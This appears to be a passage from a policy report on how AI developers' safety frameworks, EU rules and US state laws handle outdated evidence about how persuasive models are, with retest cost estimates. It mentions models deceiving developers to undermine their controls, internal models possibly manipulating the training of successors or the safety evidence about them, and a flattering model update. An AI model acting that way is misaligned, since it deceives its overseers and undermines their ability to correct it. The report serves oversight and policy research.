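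The number of participants depends on the user's tolerance. If adjusting for people's initial views reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, as in the earlier example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs:

| Difference to detect | People per model | Total for two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 288 | 576 |
| 2 points | 882 | 1,764 |
| 1 point | 3,528 | 7,056 |

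A sample of 576 people is therefore enough to detect another change as large as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, and assuming 20-minute sessions, paying the participants would cost about £2,300, plus recruitment fees and the cost of running the models.

The formula assumes that the gap between the models would have been the same under the original conditions, which may be wrong if the new participants are harder to persuade. Suppose the anchor now moves people by only 8 points and the new model by 10. Adding the 2-point gap to the anchor's original 11.76 gives 13.8, but if the new model is always 25% more persuasive, the estimate should be 14.7. A small control group would show whether the anchor's effect had changed this much, and so whether it matters which method is used.

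A retest should also use more than one prompt, because the ranking of models can depend on the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' November round, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 10.0 points with the plain instruction but trailed it by 2.7 with the facts-and-evidence prompt. Testing both prompts at the same precision requires twice as many participants.

The model used for comparison across rounds of testing should ideally remain available and unchanged. A downloadable model meets that condition, but a commercial model may be closer in skill to the models being tested, so including one of each is worthwhile if the budget allows. Researchers should also record how often each model refuses, because a new model that refuses half the time can look half as persuasive as it is.

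## How AI developers' safety frameworks handle ageing evidence

Developers set out in their safety frameworks when they will test a model again. The usual trigger is a new flagship model or a rise in general capability. Neither reliably indicates a change in persuasiveness, because post-training alone can make a model more persuasive.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks from its models. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests whether its models reach that threshold, and commits to certain measures if one does.

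Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, sets a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it or add other safeguards. It would release the model only once an internal body judged the remaining risk acceptable.

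Developers can end up relying on old evidence in several ways. A developer may skip a test because an earlier version passed. It may leave too little room between a test result and the threshold, so the next version crosses the threshold without being tested. It may also use outdated information about competitors' models. Google, for example, can treat a release as adding little risk if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. GPT-4o fitted that description in 2025 for requests to argue for violent crimes, but the later GPT-5.1 did not.

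The table compares the frameworks of four developers. OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own safety policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how it meets legal requirements. The others are Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the June 2026 framework from xAI (2026).

| Developer | Manipulation and deception | What prompts a new assessment | Can an earlier result stand in? |
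|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers manipulation, but without risk tiers | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Ordinarily yes, for models derived from one below the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | First external release of a new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version | Yes, for later versions without a material gain |
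| Anthropic | Treats deception as part of misalignment | A report every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable model | Similar models may share one analysis |
| xAI | Names harmful manipulation as a main risk | A full assessment at least once a year | Not stated, but smaller tests of updates are optional |

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. Under the version of 15 April, the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

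OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. The company would deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

The criteria suit a sudden attack better than a slow campaign. A model that moved opinion by a few points in many elections could do great harm without killing anyone, and the harm would have no clear date. OpenAI could have taken the less drastic step of moving persuasion to its "research categories", a list of capabilities that don't meet the criteria but still need work. It commits to developing tests for the capabilities on that list. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there, but not persuasion. The list covers only parts of the subject, such as social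 engineering by autonomous systems and deception that undermines safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more general criticism that the framework says almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to look for them in the system cards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. This promise does little for persuasion, because the findings cover the risks that OpenAI tracks, and persuasion is not one of them.

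OpenAI's published policies began to cover manipulation again in May 2026, with the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) presented this framework as a response to Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

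Monitoring has an advantage over published experiments because it always covers the models people are using now. But it starts only after release, and it can reveal an influence operation without showing how many readers changed their minds. The ban on campaigning is also a rule for customers, and the models don't necessarily enforce it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, for example, argued about policy whenever Chen and colleagues told them to.

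OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models that fall under the EU's AI law. It sees no need for an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days apart. At that pace, the next release is less than a month away about half the time, so this exception could often apply.

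OpenAI lists a material change in capability through further post-training as a possible reason to update a report sooner. That is the right trigger for persuasion, but OpenAI would need to test persuasion to know when such a change had occurred.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

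Google DeepMind (2026) described the design of these tests the following March, along with the study by Akbulut and colleagues. The researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after the conversation, and also give them a chance to act on their views, which shows whether their behaviour changes too.

It is harder to tell what result would reach the threshold. Google describes the threshold as exploratory and publishes no number for a "substantial" change in belief, so a reader can't tell whether an average shift of 5 points would be acceptable and one of 15 would not. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes several of the changes but objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

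The lack of a published numerical threshold matters for results such as Gemini 3 Pro's. Google found no evidence of an increase over the previous model, but the error bars were too wide to rule one out. That uncertainty can be harmless if even the top of the range is far below the threshold, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the threshold.

Developers also differ in how they treat doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out. Anthropic committed to a similar approach in its 2025 policy. Under Google's general rule, a model poses an acceptable risk if the assessment indicates that the model has not reached any threshold.

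Google's main safety margin is an "alert threshold" set slightly below the real threshold, to catch a model that might cross the real one before the next full assessment. Google doesn't publish the size of the gap between the two thresholds either, but an invented example shows how large it would need to be.

Suppose the real threshold is an average shift of 15 points and the alert threshold is 12. A model that scores 10, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, doesn't set off the alert, but its true effect could be as high as 11.5. If an update then adds 3.5 points, the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, the model could reach 15 without an alert. A safe gap between the two thresholds has to cover both the error in the test and the largest change that could occur before the next one, which here means at least 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 points instead of 3.

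### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for manipulation. In a footnote to the 2025 version, the company acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The 2026 version treats deception mainly as a sign of misalignment. Where people rely heavily on AI systems and give them access to sensitive assets, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that the systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. That case can include evidence that a model isn't inclined to deceive or manipulate users.

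A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, it includes a tiered system for evaluating models against this and other risks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two unusually precise triggers for a new round of comprehensive tests. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, which Anthropic measured by time because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy asked for it.

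These triggers never applied to persuasion. If they had, the compute trigger would have been quite sensitive to gains from size, since the slope from the 2025 experiments implies that a fourfold increase in ordinary training compute adds 1.59 × log₁₀(4), or about 1 point. The calendar trigger would have caught the change between the two GPT-4o versions, which came out nearly eight months apart. But OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 only 29 days after the March version, so probably neither trigger would have caught it. A six-month rule works for gradual improvements, but it can miss the sudden changes in behaviour that a single round of post-training can cause.

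Anthropic has since replaced both triggers with regular reports and a judgement about whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Each report covers the models that were public on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and some internal ones. Reports can be six months apart, so the list of models can be seven months old when the next report comes out. The tests may be older still, because the 30-day rule doesn't limit when Anthropic tested the models.

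An early version of Anthropic's policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A buffer for persuasion would be at least as hard to set, because a commercial model's persuasiveness is only loosely related to its size.

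xAI once had a number for dishonesty. Under the December 2025 framework from xAI (2025), the company would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a response to an earlier version with the same limit, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

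Even a weak limit on a public benchmark lets outsiders check each new release against it. xAI's June 2026 framework sets no such limit. It names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, but explains only how the company will address the other three. xAI requires evaluations before public release but doesn't specify which ones, and it promises a full assessment only once a year. When it updates a model between assessments, it "may" run smaller tests.

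### When an earlier model's result can stand in for a new one

Developers rarely spell out the reasoning that lets them reuse an old result, but it has roughly these steps:

1. The developer tested model A and found it safely below a threshold.
2. Model B is a modified version of A, or scores about the same on general benchmarks.
3. A model can't become much more dangerous without a noticeable rise in its general capability.
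4. Model B is therefore also below the threshold, and the developer doesn't need to test it fully.

OpenAI applies this reasoning to models that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains on another model's output). If the original was below the "High" threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Google checks later versions of a model after each post-training run, using characteristics such as each version's origin, size and performance on general benchmarks. It may also run small automated tests of the dangerous capability itself.

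This reasoning makes sense for some risks. A model that has become much better at helping someone design a biological weapon will probably also do better on biology questions. Running a full set of expert tests for every minor update would also take testers' time away from larger changes.

The third step is unsound for persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the same origin as the August 2024 version and probably the same size, yet it was 3.5 points more persuasive. In a check like Google's, only the general benchmarks or an optional manipulation test could have revealed the difference. Benchmarks can also indicate the wrong direction, as they did for Grok 4.

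The first step can also fail if the testers didn't get model A to show its full ability. With GPT-5, the wrong prompt nearly halved the measured effect. A developer that used only that prompt might believe the model was 5 points below the limit when it was already above it.

The reasoning is even weaker for propensity. Gemini 2.5's willingness to argue for extreme positions changed sharply between versions. The later version was more cautious, but the shared name and origin did not guarantee that it would be.

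A developer can safely reuse an old result if the original test was thorough and the model, its tools and its safeguards haven't changed. It can also do this if the safety margin is larger than any change post-training has been known to cause. A result above the threshold is easier to reuse than one below it. If model A was dangerously persuasive, a developer can assume model B is too until tests show otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, the developer has used safeguards it didn't need, but wrongly assuming a model is safe leaves the public without safeguards it does need.

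### Models in use before their release

Outside researchers can't test a model that only a company's employees can use. The frameworks cover such models unevenly, and manipulation receives less attention than other risks.

Google requires safeguards against manipulation only when it releases a model externally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff, although it assesses high-risk internal uses for misalignment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that only OpenAI employees use if those agents substantially advance the frontier. The Frontier Governance Framework mostly concerns external releases, but includes some internal models that might get around human oversight.

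Anthropic has the most specific rule. It will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It may not make that determination until some time after employees begin using the model.

Anthropic raises the possibility that models inside AI companies could manipulate how developers train successor models, or the evidence developers use to judge whether those successors are safe. In the company's experiment with Claude Code, experienced analysts usually followed the secretly assigned advice, so the concern is not purely theoretical. Staff who ask a new model to help interpret its own safety tests could be just as deferential.

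Outside reviewers can fill only part of this gap. Anthropic must commission an external review when the trust that oversees the company requests one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers judge the company's evidence and reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them to run their own experiments on the model.

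### The cost of testing people

Developers have a reasonable case against frequent large trials. OpenAI argues that it now releases models so often that it needs automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid. Anthropic once had to repeat its evaluations every three months, and finished one round three days late because its teams wanted more time to bring out what the model could do. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Neither company was discussing persuasion trials specifically, but those take longer than most automated tests.

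However, a longer interval between studies leaves more versions untested. If OpenAI released a model every eight weeks and studied persuasion every six months, about two out of three releases would have no study of their own.

A developer could run a small retest against an anchor model after each major round of post-training, and larger studies only every six months. The retest would cost about £2,300 for participants. It is too small to find subtle changes or to cover many topics and prompts, but it would probably have caught the change in GPT-4o. This schedule would follow OpenAI's principle of combining quick tests with deeper ones.

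Automated tests can't fully replace trials with people, because a model may treat simulated participants differently from real ones, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Developers therefore need some human trials to find out how far off the automated results are, and they need to repeat the comparison when the model or the simulated participants change.

Secrecy is harder to deal with than money, because a company may not want hundreds of strangers talking to a model it hasn't announced. It could withhold the model's name from participants, or start the trial on the day of release and publish the result a few weeks later. The second option would leave the first users unprotected but still produce evidence well before most journal articles about the model appeared.

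## How regulators should read findings about superseded models

A regulator investigating past harm needs evidence about the model people were using at the time, even if its developer has since replaced it, while one deciding whether to require safeguards needs to know what current models can do. European law involves both kinds of decision. American state laws on frontier AI barely cover manipulation, so they rarely require developers to produce evidence about it.

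### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
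- The techniques substantially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

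A high score in a persuasion experiment is weak evidence of a violation, however recent the model, because the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion and a 12-point shift in opinion may come from accurate arguments. But the manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, so a chatbot that learned manipulative techniques in training can violate the ban if the other conditions hold.

Authorities don't have to wait for harm to happen. According to the European Commission, they can judge a system's likely effects from "existing scientific knowledge and methods" and from information about its impact in real life. An older experiment on how people respond to false urgency may help with this long after the chatbot it tested is no longer in use, because people change more slowly than models do. But it can't show how often the system under investigation creates false urgency. For that, an authority needs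 the system's chat logs or a new test.

Regulators investigating harm that has already happened need to test the model involved, not the newest one. A complaint about the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, would require evidence about that update, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, but they don't promise to keep a working copy of the model.

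The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, added two bans, neither of which concerns manipulation. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The law also made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office* (2026). A case about ChatGPT would therefore usually go to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

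### When European rules require a new assessment

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess in their most advanced models. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must set measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the Code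 unless OpenAI gave the AI Office a different version.

A signatory must complete a full assessment before releasing a model and send the AI Office a report on it. It must update the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, and new evidence that the original tests don't reflect how the model behaves outside them. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update reports on the most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions.

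Because this trigger mentions post-training, it covers changes like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. But the developer decides whether a change is material. Signatories must run lighter tests at points they choose, for example after a certain time or amount of computing. The trigger will work for manipulation only if one of those tests measures manipulation.

Developers can also reuse results. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The developer then needs no outside evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates stop too. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker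 calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause".

A reference model must normally have passed a full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without one, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A chain of comparisons could therefore begin with a model whose persuasiveness nobody measured.

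Quick benchmarks are a weak basis for comparing a new model's persuasiveness with that of a reference model. Samwald and colleagues require a wide safety margin for measurement error, so the AI Office could reasonably reject a comparison unless the developer has shown that its benchmark predicts results from tests with people. Mistakes also take time to correct. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped, and a company that releases a model every eight weeks could release three more in that time.

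### What American state laws cover

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

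An AI campaign that shifted votes would not meet this definition. Fraud could, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretense, but only if the model acted largely on its own and caused more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. If a person used a chatbot to defraud pensioners, that would not qualify.

SB 53 covers one form of deception more directly. A developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives the developer, not just users, to undermine the developer's controls. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

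When a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They also explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. From 2027, a state department will review the law's definitions each year, but only those of frontier models and their developers. The department is not required to consider adding manipulation to the catastrophic risks the law covers.

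New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report incidents, including a model's deception of its developer, within 72 hours, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company relies on an old test, but only for risks the audit covers.

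### How official reviews cope with delay

Governments rarely read individual experiments, so they depend on reviews, which add their own delay. If a review is published once a year, a study published at a random time comes out an average of six months before the next edition. If the review is updated every four months, the average delay falls to two months.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supplements its main edition with interim updates. The second, from November 2025, notes that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. Interim updates work well for facts like this, which reviewers can check in a day. They help less with persuasion because a review can only include finished experiments, and some of the models tested will already have successors.

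The UK's AI Security Institute also reports trends. Gringras and Salahshoor say it treats each benchmark result as a snapshot and focuses on how results change across models and testing methods. A trend can remain informative after all its models have been superseded, but only if it tracks the right variable. For commercial models, regulators would learn more from a chart of persuasive effect by release date than by model size, provided the prompts, issues and anchor model stayed the same.

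### Which remedies would shorten the delay

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items that researchers would report about the model they tested and how they tested it. The checklist would let a regulator see what an old result applies to, which is often impossible now, though it would not make studies appear sooner. Among articles on models that can reason at length, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. That setting can greatly affect results, as it did in tests of whether Gemini 3 Pro would argue for extreme acts. Completing the checklist should take researchers little time, but journal editors would have to enforce it, and regulators still couldn't tell from it whether better prompts would have changed the result.

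Releasing findings earlier removes the wait after submission, which had a median of 137 days in Gabashvili's audit. However, regulators would then be reading unreviewed work. They could reduce that risk by asking a statistician to rerun the analysis from the published data. The Code helps outside evaluators because a developer generally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, but that is still six weeks. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 in the two weeks after its system card came out and then waited the full six weeks would have published on the day GPT-6 Astra's card came out.

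Most of the delay comes before submission. Gabashvili suggests versioned research, in which a team would keep its experimental design and add dated results for each new model instead of writing a new paper each time. The team would need lasting funding, though, and researchers may get less credit for updating a study than for publishing a new one.

Researchers also lose time by starting with an old or cheap model. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to give researchers access to current models. Signatories of the Code must already give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Refusals are less likely to hide what those versions can do. But researchers with free access still need money to pay participants. Gringras and Salahshoor also don't know why researchers choose older models, so free access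 may change less than they hope.

Regular retests by a public body would shorten the delay most. The body could have its design and ethical approval ready, start on the day of a release and publish within weeks. If five developers each released a model every eight weeks, it would run about 32 retests a year. At £2,300 each, small trials with an anchor model, as described earlier, would cost about £75,000 a year in participant payments. Trials large enough to detect a difference of 1 point would cost about £900,000 a year. Staff, recruitment fees and extra prompts would add to both figures.

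With 32 trials a year and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each, one or two would wrongly indicate a change. The body should therefore repeat any surprising result before anyone acts on it. The small trials would also miss about one in five real changes of 3.5 points.

### Whether to act on projections or wait for evidence

Published evidence nearly always concerns superseded models, so supporters of early action argue that regulators who insist on evidence about current ones may never act in time. Samwald and colleagues partly accept this reasoning. They invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete, and want signatories to consider where research is heading when they identify risks. A signatory's safety margin must also allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability.

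There is also an argument that developers should do the testing, since they have the model before anyone else and can test it most cheaply. If regulators have to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer benefits from never measuring how persuasive its model is.

The opposing side wants requirements to follow evidence that risk has changed. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that reporting every six months was not "risk-based" and would divert safety researchers to writing redundant documents. It proposed updates only after major changes in a model's risk profile. It also objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access and engineering support.

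The objection to routine paperwork is reasonable when a model hasn't changed, and the final Code makes an exception for that case. But a developer can't notice a major shift in persuasiveness unless it keeps testing, so waiting for evidence works only if someone has a duty to collect it.

For persuasion, projecting from training compute was hardly more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed. A regulator who restricted chatbots because of such a projection could block useful conversations, such as those that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, to prevent a harm that might not exist.

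The two sides conflict less once it is clear which measure a regulator is considering. A new test costs a developer little and does no lasting damage if the projection was wrong, so a plausible projection is enough to require one. A fine of 7% of turnover needs evidence about the system the company supplied. Temporary limits on a product fall in between, and the evidence needed for them depends on how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible.

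### A regulator with an 18-month-old finding

Suppose a small European country is due to vote in early April 2027. In December 2026, its electoral regulator has only one trial of chatbot persuasion in the country's language, published in June 2025. In that trial, 500 people talked with a chatbot and 500 with human canvassers. The chatbot moved opinions by 1 point more than the canvassers did, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and the researchers reported "no advantage over humans".

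The finding was weak even when it was new, because the true difference could have been anything from 2.1 points in the canvassers' favour to 4.1 points in the chatbot's. The top of that range is close to AI's lead over champion debaters in the 2026 contest.

The model is also older than the article. If it was 474 days old at publication, the median in Gabashvili's audit, it is now nearly three years old. The slope for all models in the 2025 experiments implies a gain of about 1.1 points a year, which would raise the chatbot's lead from 1 point to about 4. The slope for developers' own models implies a gain of only 0.2 points a year, which would raise the lead to 1.6 points.

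A regulator that acts on projections would assume a lead of about 4 points. It could warn the parties and ask the AI Office whether developers have tested manipulation in the country's language. Those steps would do little harm if the projection were wrong. Banning campaign chatbots would be much harder to justify, since the two projections differ by a factor of more than two and the likely effect on the election is small if few voters reply.

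A regulator that waits for evidence would keep the 2025 conclusion until a newer trial replaced it, but a journal article submitted today would typically appear in late April, after the vote. The regulator would also have to explain why it ignored the 2026 contest, in which newer models clearly beat human experts. That contest was in English and about British policies, so the models' lead may be smaller in another language, but it is no longer sensible to assume by default that they have no advantage.

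Both regulators would do better to commission a retest, which fits into the four months before the election. If the original chatbot is still available, it can serve as the anchor. With 288 people per model and the 15-point standard deviation used earlier, the comparison between the old and new chatbots has a standard error of 1.25 points. The original comparison with canvassers had a standard error of 1.58. The new chatbot's estimated lead over canvassers is the old lead plus the gain in the retest, so its margin of error is:

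1.96 × √(1.58² + 1.25²) ≈ 4 points

If the new chatbot beats the old one by 3.5 points, its estimated lead over canvassers is 4.5 points, with a range from 0.5 to 8.5. That is enough to reject "no advantage". If the two chatbots tie, the estimate stays at 1 point, and "no advantage" can't be rejected. Adding participants to the retest would help only a little, because even a perfect retest would leave the 3.1-point margin of error from the original comparison with canvassers. The regulator would have to pay for a new comparison with canvassers to get a precise answer, or if the developer had withdrawn the old chatbot.

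A clear lead would give the regulator grounds to approach the AI Office, because evidence that undermines earlier tests is a reason for a developer to update its report. It would not by itself show a violation of the manipulation ban.
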